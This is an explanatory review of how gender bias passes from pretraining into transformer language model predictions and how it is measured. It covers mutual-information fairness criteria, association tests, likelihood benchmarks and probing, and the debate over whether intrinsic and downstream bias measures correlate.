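# Information-theoretic measures of gender bias propagation in transformer language models

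## How gender bias can pass from pretraining to a prediction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in context. Most current ones are transformers, neural networks that turn each word of a text into a vector of numbers and use the other words to revise that vector at each layer. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, which is called pretraining, and then adapt it to specific tasks. During pretraining, the model learns grammar and facts, but also which words tend to appear near "she" and which near "he". Some of those associations carry over into the predictions of systems that people later build on the model.

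A model has gender bias when its associations or predictions depend systematically on gender and nothing in the task justifies it. The bias propagates when gender associations pass from training text into a pretrained model and then into the predictions of a system built on it. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, provides ways to measure in bits how much gender information is present at a given stage. Broader definitions of gender bias are common. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021), which covers 304 papers, starts from "systematic, unequal treatment" on the basis of gender. It distinguishes allocational harm, the unjust distribution of opportunities and resources, from representational harm, the discriminatory portrayal of a group. A classifier that helps recruiters find candidates can cause allocational harm without producing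 any offensive text.

### From text to prediction

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) uses a hypothetical registered nurse, Nancy Lee, to illustrate the task of predicting a person's occupation from an online biography. The system reads her biography without the sentence that names her job. The remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes, and it includes the words "She" and "Nancy". Her clinical experience, unlike the pronoun, is a good reason to output "nurse".

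A biased prediction can start with the pretraining corpus, which comes largely from the web. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* that language models can perpetuate or even amplify the social biases in this text. During pretraining, a masked language model learns to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, while a causal language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. Neither objective distinguishes stereotypes from other patterns in the text.

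In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public snapshots from throughout its training. Its scores on two stereotype benchmarks rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pretraining, alongside its general language ability. They conjecture that this happens because stereotypes are frequent co-occurrence patterns, which a model picks up as it learns enough of such patterns to write fluently.

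The pretrained model M converts a biography S into a vector, h = M(S), that represents the whole text. A small classification layer g then turns the vector into a prediction, g(h). (The notation follows *FairLangProc*, by Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025.) *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) uses RoBERTa, a masked model with 120 million parameters, as M, and a single linear layer that outputs a probability for each profession as g.

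The two usual ways to adapt the model to the task are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues training on labelled biographies, which fits the classification layer and normally changes the weights of M as well. Prompting leaves every weight unchanged and puts the task in the input, which contains the biography, a question about the person's job and perhaps a few solved examples. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bias after Prompting* that with fixed weights, a before-and-after comparison isolates the effect of the prompt, whereas fine-tuning introduces new data with its own biases.

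Gender can affect the prediction "nurse" in several ways. The biography reveals the person's gender, and pretraining may have taught the model to associate "she" with nursing. Fine-tuning can independently teach the same association, since occupations in the fine-tuning data are rarely gender-balanced. Orgad and colleagues note, for example, that only about 15% of the software engineers in the biography data are women. Any mixture of these could produce a disparity in the final predictions, but only the association learned in pretraining counts as propagation.

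### Where the measures sit

Researchers classify bias measures by the inputs they need. Intrinsic measures use only the model's representations or word probabilities, together with some way of marking gender. The best-known examples are association tests, which compare how close gendered words lie to other words in the vector space. Extrinsic measures evaluate the predictions or text that a system produces in a downstream task, for instance by checking whether the occupation classifier makes more errors on women's biographies.

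A language model with a worse intrinsic bias score does not necessarily behave worse in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) called the field's long-held belief that it does an untested assumption, and advised engineers to test their applications directly. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared intrinsic measures with measures of bias in applications across 19 language models. They found that the two do not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched metrics and noisy test data.

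Nor is there one agreed measure of propagation. The literature has several, and each sits at a different point of the pipeline.

Yahia and colleagues measure how much more often two words occur together in the corpus than they would by chance, compare that figure for a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical wording, and correlate the result with the model's preference between the two. The correlation is absent in an untrained model and consistently significant from training step 2,000 onward. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022) uses regression to test whether biases in the fine-tuning data explain the finished classifier's disparities. Orgad and colleagues measure description length in fine-tuned models, which reflects how easily a small classifier learns to predict gender from the models' internal representations.

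To study prompting, Sivakumar and colleagues measure how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun than when it contains a female one, and correlate the differences before prompting with those after. Finally, the input itself can shift the prediction. *Guilt by Association* (2026) opens each prompt with a sentence that mentions a gendered concept only as part of the scene, then asks for the person's likely gender. Across nine models, female-associated concepts raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%.

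These numbers are on different scales, and correlations are especially easy to over-interpret. In the experiments of Sivakumar and colleagues, the average selection bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 21.96% to 9.88% when they posed the task as a question without examples, but the correlation across occupations was still at least 0.94. The size of the bias more than halved, while the pattern of which jobs lean male and which lean female changed little. Both are relevant to propagation, but the correlation measures only the pattern.

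### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Write Z for a person's gender, Y for the true occupation and R for the system's prediction. The entropy of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(R) = −Σ p(r) log₂ p(r)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has none. Conditional entropy, H(R|Z), is the uncertainty about R that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

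I(R;Z) = H(R) − H(R|Z)

Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable reveals about another, and it is the same in both directions. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) explains that if a language's adjectives have an entropy of 10 bits and share 1 bit with the grammatical gender of the noun, then knowing the gender leaves 9 bits of uncertainty about the adjective.

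Conditional mutual information asks the same question among cases that already agree on a third variable:

I(R;Z|Y) = H(R|Y) − H(R|Y,Z)

For the biographies, it is what gender still reveals about the prediction once the true occupation is known.

The remaining quantity compares two distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

and it is zero only when the two are identical. It is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite as soon as p allows an outcome that q rules out. The second property causes trouble in practice. Orgad and colleagues could not use the divergence for one of their fairness metrics because some occupations did not occur among the predictions for both genders. They substituted the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

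A small example ties these together. Suppose a test set holds equal numbers of women and men, and the classifier labels 80% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses and everybody else as surgeons. Half of all predictions are "nurse", so H(R) = 1 bit. Within either gender the split is 80 to 20, which gives

H(R|Z) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722

and therefore I(R;Z) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Someone who sees only the predictions and bets "woman" on every nurse and "man" on every surgeon wins four times out of five, yet has gained barely more than a quarter of a bit. Bits and accuracy are different scales.

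Calculating the divergence gives the same figure. Predictions for women follow the distribution (0.8, 0.2) and predictions overall follow (0.5, 0.5), so the divergence of the first from the second is 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4 = 0.278. The divergence for men is the same. Mutual information is always the average divergence of each group's distribution from the overall distribution, weighted by group size.

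For categories, all of this can be calculated by counting. Representations are harder because each consists of hundreds of continuous numbers, and no two biographies share one. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, addressed a milder form of this problem, in which the scores are continuous. They trained a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the score, then averaged the logarithm of the ratio of its predicted probability to the base rate. The estimate depends on the quality of this classifier, and they note that when it predicts badly, it is difficult to know whether the score is fair or the classifier is a poor fit.

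### Three criteria of fairness

The mutual information between prediction and gender does not by itself distinguish a stereotyping classifier from an accurate one when women and men are unequally represented in the occupations. Suppose that 80% of the women in the test set really are nurses, 80% of the men really are surgeons, and the classifier never errs. Its predictions show the same 80/20 pattern and carry the same 0.278 bits about gender. But it gives women and men with the same true occupation the same label, so I(R;Z|Y) = 0.

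Fairness research has three standard criteria for keeping such cases apart, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Fairness and machine learning*, treat in textbook form. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, state each as an information quantity that should be zero:

- Independence, I(R;Z) = 0: women and men receive each prediction at the same rate.
- Separation, I(R;Z|Y) = 0: women and men with the same true occupation receive each prediction at the same rate.
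- Sufficiency, I(Y;Z|R) = 0: among people with the same prediction, gender reveals nothing more about the true occupation.

Unlike a yes-or-no test, these quantities measure how far a system is from meeting a criterion. Dividing each quantity by the relevant entropy of gender puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, although Hertweck and Räz leave open what the values in between mean philosophically.

Performance gaps are the more familiar way to report the same kind of failure. The true-positive-rate gap for an occupation y is

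Gap(y) = P(R=y | Z=female, Y=y) − P(R=y | Z=male, Y=y)

that is, the share of women in the occupation whom the classifier labels correctly, minus the share of men. Analogous gaps exist for false positives and for precision. Orgad and colleagues condense the gaps over all occupations in two ways. The sum of their absolute values shows how differently the system treats the genders. The correlation between each occupation's gap and its percentage of women shows whether the differences follow existing imbalances, whatever their size.

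If separation holds, every true-positive-rate gap is zero. The converse is true for two occupations but not for twenty-eight, because a classifier could misclassify the same share of female and male surgeons but label the misclassified women "nurse" and the misclassified men "physician".

Three variations on the nurse-and-surgeon example show that a classifier can meet one criterion and fail another. In the second, half of each gender are nurses, and the classifier makes only stereotypical errors, labelling 60% of female surgeons as nurses and 60% of male nurses as surgeons. In the third, the occupations split 80/20 again, but the classifier predicts "nurse" equally often for both genders by labelling three in eight female nurses as surgeons and three in eight male surgeons as nurses.

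| Case | Independence (bits) | Separation (bits) | Sufficiency (bits) | Gap for nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations split 80/20, no errors | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occupations balanced, stereotyped errors | 0.278 | 0.396 | 0.118 | +0.60 |
| Occupations split 80/20, predictions evened out | 0 | 0.118 | 0.396 | −0.375 |

The rows obey an identity that *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) derives from the chain rule of mutual information:

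I(R;Z|Y) + I(Y;Z) = I(Y;Z|R) + I(R;Z)

The term I(Y;Z) is a property of the data, so no classifier can change it. If it is positive, independence and sufficiency cannot both hold, because their two quantities must add up to at least I(Y;Z). If it is zero, separation holds exactly when independence and sufficiency both hold. Orgad and colleagues make it zero in their test set by subsampling biographies so that each profession has as many women as men. On such a test set, a perfect classifier's predictions would carry no gender information.

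Separation comes closest to defining gender bias as a dependence on gender that the task does not justify, because it allows only the dependence explained by the true occupation, Y. Its weakness is that it takes Y as given. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, a perfect classifier would reproduce that result and still satisfy separation. Hertweck and Räz therefore class separation and sufficiency as conservative measures, because both reach their minimum when prediction is perfect. The choice between the two also matters. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of rearrest, both sides were correct but used different measures. The news organisation ProPublica alleged racial bias based on a version of separation, and the developer replied that the scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants, which is a version of sufficiency.

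### Two datasets and what they call gender

Much of the evidence on propagation comes from two English test collections. The first, Bias in Bios, is the source of the running example. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept 397,340 biographies in twenty-eight occupations, ranging from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They gave each biography a binary gender label based on its pronouns, reasoning that people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person.

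Their own classifiers predate the use of transformers for the task, but later results followed the same pattern. The simplest one used only the set of words in each text, with names and pronouns left in, and recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter relying on it would have seen a pool more male than the profession. Yet among true surgeons, gender carries only about 0.01 bits of information about whether the classifier recognises them, and the figure would be only 0.02 if half of them were women. Mutual information grows roughly with the square of a small gap, so a low value does not prove that a system is harmless.

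Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" narrowed the gaps but did not close them. A classifier could still tell women from men with 68.2% accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of each in every occupation. Words such as "husband" and "mother" were among its strongest cues.

WinoBias, the second collection, tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote its 3,160 sentences around forty occupations. Each sentence mentions two people only by their jobs and uses a pronoun for one of them, as in "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy." A second version replaces "he" with "she". A version is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the majority gender of the job it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. A system passes if it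 is equally accurate on both. One type of sentence requires knowledge of the world to work out the reference, while in the other type the syntax helps. The three systems tested scored an average of 21.1 points higher on the pro-stereotypical versions in F1, an accuracy score that combines precision and recall.

In WinoBias, both the pronoun and the occupation have a gender. An occupation counts as female if women held most of its jobs in US labour statistics for 2017, and as male otherwise. Carpenters were 2% women and nurses 90%, but the rule also makes "designer" female at 54% and "salesperson" male at 48%. When Orgad and colleagues test how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model on these sentences, they mask the pronouns and use the occupation's stereotypical gender as the label. On Bias in Bios, the label is the gender of the person in the biography. High extractability on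 WinoBias therefore indicates that the model has learned a stereotype about a job, while on Bias in Bios it may indicate only that the text contained the word "she".

Both datasets have labels for only two genders, a limitation that Stańczak and Augenstein find in most of the field. Steinberg and colleagues define their measures for any number of categories, so the mathematics does not require this limit.

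## The case for association tests

One pretrained model can be used in many products, such as recruiting tools and translation services. Its developers cannot test them all, because most do not exist yet when the model is released. An association test needs only the model and a few lists of words, so developers can run it before anyone has picked a task, without labelled data or fine-tuning. For example, a standard test of whether a model links men with mathematics and women with the arts uses 32 words.

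Association tests also help separate the bias a model acquired in pretraining from the bias it learned in fine-tuning. A disparity in a finished classifier may come from the fine-tuning data, but a score taken before fine-tuning cannot. Studying how bias propagates therefore requires a measurement at that earlier stage.

Association tests also have a counterpart in psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words under paired headings, and researchers take faster responses as a sign that a person closely associates the paired concepts. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted this method to language models in 2017 with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures the closeness of word vectors instead of reaction times. Its ten original tests copy tests that human subjects had taken. In *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*,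 Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) value this parallel because it targets implicit associations, which a direct question may miss. They also repeat a warning from earlier work that the two procedures differ too much to compare the size of a model's score with the size of a person's.

### How WEAT turns distances into a score

WEAT takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. To look for gender bias in occupations, X could hold stereotypically male jobs, Y stereotypically female jobs, A male words and B female words. For each target word w, the test computes

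u(w) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B

where cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive u means that the word lies closer to the male words. The WEAT score is the sum of u over X minus the sum over Y, and the effect size rescales the comparison:

d = [mean u over X − mean u over Y] / standard deviation of u over X and Y together

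These invented figures show the calculation for four jobs:

| Target word | Mean cosine with "he", "him" | Mean cosine with "she", "her" | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 0.40 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| carpenter | 0.35 | 0.15 | +0.20 |
| nurse | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| secretary | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The WEAT score is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. The two group means are +0.15 and −0.15, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158 = 1.90.

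With target sets of equal size, d cannot exceed 2, so this example is close to the maximum even though no u is larger than 0.20. If a debiasing method shrank every u by the same factor, even to a tenth of its value, d would still be 1.90. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets of jobs separate by gender, not the absolute strength of the associations.

### From single words to sentences

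WEAT requires one fixed vector per word. Older embedding algorithms such as word2vec and fastText produce these, but a transformer computes a new vector for a word in every sentence. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) therefore inserts each word into a simple template, such as "This is the ___." It represents each sentence as a single vector and applies the WEAT formula to those vectors. In BERT, a masked model from Google, the sentence vector belongs to a special token at the start of the input.

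The method assumes that the templates do not affect the result. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* by computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that BERT gives to gendered words in different templates. Relative to "This is the ___", the divergence was 0.05 nats for "That is the ___" and 0.22 for "The ___ is here." But it was 0.83 for a supposedly neutral template, "The ___ is a" followed by a hidden word. That is higher than the 0.72 for a clearly non-neutral template, "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills".

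The bias scores were unstable too. When Delobelle and colleagues scored twenty random subsets of professions, the rankings of the subsets differed quite a lot between some pairs of neutral templates, and a few correlations were negative. The scores agreed better across templates when they used the vector of the inserted word instead of the sentence vector. A low SEAT score is thus weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Hossain, Haque and colleagues note in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) that the test's designers cautioned against treating a low score as evidence of no bias.

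The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) accepts that context matters and samples it. For each word, it picks a short passage from Reddit that contains the word, takes the word's vector there, and computes a WEAT effect size from one such set of vectors. It repeats this with new passages many times and pools the results d₁, d₂, … as a weighted average:

D = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

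Here Vᵢ is the sampling variance of the i-th effect size and σ² is the variance between samples, so noisier estimates count for less. Medical researchers pool clinical trials this way. If three samples gave effect sizes of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1 with equal weights, CEAT's combined effect size would be 0.5, while a test with one fixed context could have returned any of the three.

### Likelihood benchmarks and the meaning of 50

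CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use a model's word probabilities instead of its vectors. Crowdworkers wrote the sentence pairs in both. The sentences in each pair differ by only a few words, and one is stereotypical while the other is less stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. The two benchmarks score different words.

CrowS-Pairs scores the words that two paired sentences share. For the constructed pair "He is a brilliant surgeon" and "She is a brilliant surgeon", the test hides "is", "a", "brilliant" and "surgeon" one at a time, keeps the pronoun visible, and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. Scoring the pronoun itself would mix the effect of the stereotype with the effect of "he" being a more common word. BERT, for example, completes "___ is a doctor" with "He" 62% of the time and "She" 32% of the time, partly because "he" is more common overall.

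StereoSet does the reverse and scores the words that differ, given the words the sentences share. In a pair such as "The girl was gentle" and "The girl was ambitious", it compares the probabilities of the two adjectives. It also includes meaningless completions to check whether the model assigns them lower probabilities than meaningful ones.

For both benchmarks the bias score is a percentage:

score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher) / (all pairs)

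A model with no systematic preference would favour the stereotype in half the pairs, so 50 is the neutral score. But a model never trained on English would also score about 50, which is why StereoSet includes meaningless completions. A model with strong stereotypes in half the pairs and equally strong opposite preferences in the rest would score about 50 too. The score also ignores the size of each preference, so a near tie counts as much as a strong preference.

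Zalkikar and Chandra (2025), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, report overall scores for BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. These range from 56.8 to 60.5 on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.2 to 61.4 on StereoSet. They cover race, religion and other categories as well as gender. For gender alone, scores are lower on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall scores, because a model that chose at random on the 1,508 pairs of CrowS-Pairs would score within about 2.5 points of 50 95% of the time.

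The choice of formula matters more. On the same CrowS-Pairs sentences, BERT scores 60.5 with the original formula but 48.3 with a later one that leaves every word visible while the model predicts it. The first score indicates a clear stereotypical preference, and the second a slight preference in the opposite direction.

### Do the scores predict downstream bias?

All of this would matter less if the scores predicted how systems behave. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues call the link between scores and behavior an untested assumption. They counted 34 papers from 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT. They argue that WEAT began as an indicator that bias exists and that the field later repurposed it as a predictor.

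They tested the link with word2vec and fastText embeddings. To get a wide range of bias levels, they made the embeddings both less and more biased than normal, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by adjusting the trained vectors. They then froze the embeddings and used them to train systems for English coreference resolution and for hate speech detection in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of trained models, they plotted WEAT effect sizes against gaps in precision or recall for 32 combinations of test, embedding and task, four of which concerned migrants instead of gender.

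Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no consistent relationship between WEAT scores and bias in downstream tasks. For word2vec, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the gender gap on WinoBias, but for fastText it had none. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with the recall gap was moderately positive when they moved the vectors and moderately negative when they edited the training text. In Spanish, they found no positive correlation for gender. They still recommend WEAT for describing bias in human texts, but not for judging whether a debiasing method has worked.

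Word2vec and fastText are not transformers, but Cao and colleagues extended the question to nineteen pretrained transformers, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Their downstream tests covered toxicity detection, hate speech detection, and the sentiment, toxicity and stereotypes in generated text. For each model, they measured how much scores varied between social groups, then correlated the intrinsic and extrinsic results across models. Ten of the 29 correlations concerned gender, and they ranged from −0.32 to 0.54. For gender, CEAT's correlations with its four extrinsic measures were all 0.21 or lower, and StereoSet's two correlations were both negative.

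Delobelle and colleagues compared five intrinsic measures with three extrinsic ones, from Bias in Bios and WinoBias, on five masked language models. They found "no tangible evidence" that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias, and advised against measures based on embeddings. But the SEAT variant that uses the vector of the inserted word correlated strongly with the gender gaps on Bias in Bios, and CrowS-Pairs correlated more weakly with two of the extrinsic measures. With only five models, a correlation must also exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, if each model contributes one data point, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate relationship.

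### The reply: the two ends measured different things

Defenders of association tests object that these comparisons were unfair. The test on mathematics and the arts concerns school subjects, while WinoBias concerns occupations. Even the career list in WEAT consists of words like "salary", "office" and "corporation", and does not include occupations such as nurse or carpenter. A weak correlation between measures of two different stereotypes does not show that either measure is wrong.

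Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the English experiments with this mismatch removed. For WinoBias, they used the dataset's own occupations as target words and "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attribute words. For hate speech, they selected words that were characteristic of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets about men and women. They produced 45 embeddings with different levels of bias and computed rank correlations, which gave the following ranges across both embedding algorithms:

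| Word lists for WEAT | Correlation with WinoBias gaps | Correlation with gender gaps in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Original lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Lists from the downstream data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

The rise from about zero to 0.9 on WinoBias is the best evidence the defenders have. But Katô and Miyao also used expanded versions of each set of word lists to make the embeddings more or less biased. In the matched condition, they were therefore changing the embeddings of the same occupations that WinoBias tests, whereas in the original condition they were mostly changing those of other words. Some of the rise may come from this more direct intervention and not from better measurement. Even when the matched WEAT score was zero, the system still showed bias on WinoBias, with a gap of about 0.1 in F1.

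Association tests still did not predict bias in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias resembles an association test because the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, while a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. If they are right, association tests predict bias best in tasks that closely resemble the tests themselves.

Cao and colleagues had already tried a similar correction for transformers. CEAT normally compares pleasant with unpleasant words, and they replaced these with toxic and non-toxic ones. The correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91, although the 0.91 is based on only twelve of the nineteen models because they could not use the other seven for text generation. The correlation rose only from −0.12 to 0.04 for toxicity detection and from −0.12 to 0.17 for hate speech detection.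 Matching the definitions of bias helped in all three tasks, but it made CEAT a useful predictor only for text generation.

Downstream (extrinsic) measures are also noisy. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts a hundred times each, and the share of completions with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6% when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes output more random. A low correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic measures can therefore result from an unreliable extrinsic measure as easily as from a bad intrinsic one.

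Mismatched data also affects measures other than association tests. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with bias in a task when both used the same dataset. When computed on WinoBias instead, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in that bias.

The reply partly succeeds, but it weakens the original argument. If an association test is predictive only with words from the downstream data, its users must know the task in advance, which makes a general-purpose score for a pretrained model much less appealing. The test still takes little compute, because it can be run without training the downstream system.

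### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Zalkikar and Chandra recently tested whether likelihood measures detect bias that researchers have deliberately added to a model. They continued the training of four masked models on either the stereotypical or the anti-stereotypical sentences of CrowS-Pairs, then checked whether each measure moved in the right direction for each of nine types of bias. The CrowS-Pairs measure moved correctly in 94% of 72 cases. Three new or modified measures, which compare the hidden word's probability or rank with that of the model's best guess, moved correctly in all of them. Likelihood measures can evidently detect a change in what a model has learned. But the researchers trained and tested on the same sentences, and they did not examine whether the added bias carried over to any downstream task.

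In *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) tested whether stereotypes about women in a model's embeddings also appear in its output. They measured seven categories of stereotypes in BERT and in the base and chat versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, using hidden-word predictions to test BERT's output and story completions to test LLaMA-2's. The correlation between embeddings and output was 0.55 for the chat model (p = 0.0008) and 0.39 for BERT (p = 0.054), while the base LLaMA-2 gave inconsistent results.

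This result supports association methods more than the earlier studies did, but it answers a different question. Cao and colleagues asked whether models with worse scores behave worse, while Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem asked whether the stereotypes in a single model's embeddings are the ones that appear in its text. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation, and completing a story is different from making a decision about a job applicant. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem associate the chat model's closer match with instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, though a single pair of models cannot establish that.

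*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) located a female–male direction in the embeddings of four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and used it to measure how feminine each model's representation of a first name was. More feminine representations often raised the probability of female-dominated jobs in an occupation prediction task, but these representations were not reliable enough to detect biased predictions. Such results fit the observation in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) that researchers increasingly treat bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements".

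All the tests described so far require access to a model's vectors or word probabilities, which the developers of many large commercial models do not provide. Abramski and colleagues argue that prompting avoids this problem, and that the disappointing correlations apply only to tests that read a model's internals. In one prompt-based test, a researcher asks a chatbot to assign each word in a list, such as "home", "career", "art" and "science", to Julia or to Ben. Their own method collects a model's free associations, builds a network from them and simulates how activation spreads from one word to others. The same calculation can be run on people's free associations, which gives a human score for comparison.

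## How description length measures gender information

Association tests depend heavily on which words the researcher picks, whereas probes do not need word lists. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, here gender, from a model's representations while the model stays frozen. For the biographies, the probe receives the vector h for a text such as Nancy Lee's and has to output "woman" or "man". If it does well on biographies outside its training data, the vectors must contain information about gender.

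A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy reflects what the probe learned as well as what the language model learned. Researchers still use accuracy to score probes. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to predict whether the name signed at the end of a text was female or male. Their accuracy peaked at 71.7% in layer 5 of 28.

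### Why accuracy misleads

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers, and a standard task in which the probe labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They built a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The tags are unrelated to English grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

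A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real tags, 97.2%, but only 71.2% on the random ones. The difference between a probe's two accuracies, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 4.5 points for the first probe and 26.0 for the second.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to recognise. Shrinking a probe's hidden layer to 10 units cut accuracy on the random tags from 92.8% to 80.6% and barely affected the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to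 constrain a probe, did not consistently improve selectivity.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy, but this check has problems. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot help a probe predict random labels. For example, a vector that identifies the word "surgeon" helps a probe look up the tag randomly assigned to that word.

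Control tasks are also a poor fit for biographies. They work because words recur, so a tag memorised in training is useful on the test set. Biographies do not recur, so a probe tested on random labels for new biographies would score at chance however much it had memorised. In WinoBias, however, the same forty occupations appear repeatedly, and a probe could memorise the stereotypical gender of each one. Orgad and colleagues guarded against this by sorting the data so that occupations enter the training set gradually and the probe is always evaluated on occupations it has not seen.

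Another problem, besides memorisation, is that probes do surprisingly well on models that have learned nothing. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, credit this finding to Zhang and Bowman (2018). When Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, and a probe with enough training data can learn to undo much of the scrambling. An untrained network likewise turns "she" and "he" into different vectors, so a probe can predict gender accurately even if pretraining contributed nothing.

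### A representation has no more information than its text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe must be a weak one. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information. With Z for gender and h for the representation, the target is

I(h;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The last term is unknown, but a probe provides an upper limit for it. If the probe gives the correct label a probability q, that label costs −log₂ q bits, and the average cost, called the cross-entropy, can never fall below H(Z|h). Subtracting it from H(Z) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

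H(Z) − H_q(Z|h) ≤ I(h;Z)

The bound tightens as the probe's probabilities get closer to the true ones. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe, however complex. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer. They also object to selectivity because it penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

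This view, taken to its logical conclusion, undermines probing. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no computation on data can increase the information it carries about something else. Since h is computed from the text S, I(h;Z) cannot exceed I(S;Z). Suppose also that no two texts produce the same vector, a mild assumption for vectors of continuous numbers. Then someone with unlimited computing power could recover the text from the vector, so I(S;Z) cannot exceed I(h;Z) either, and the two must be equal.

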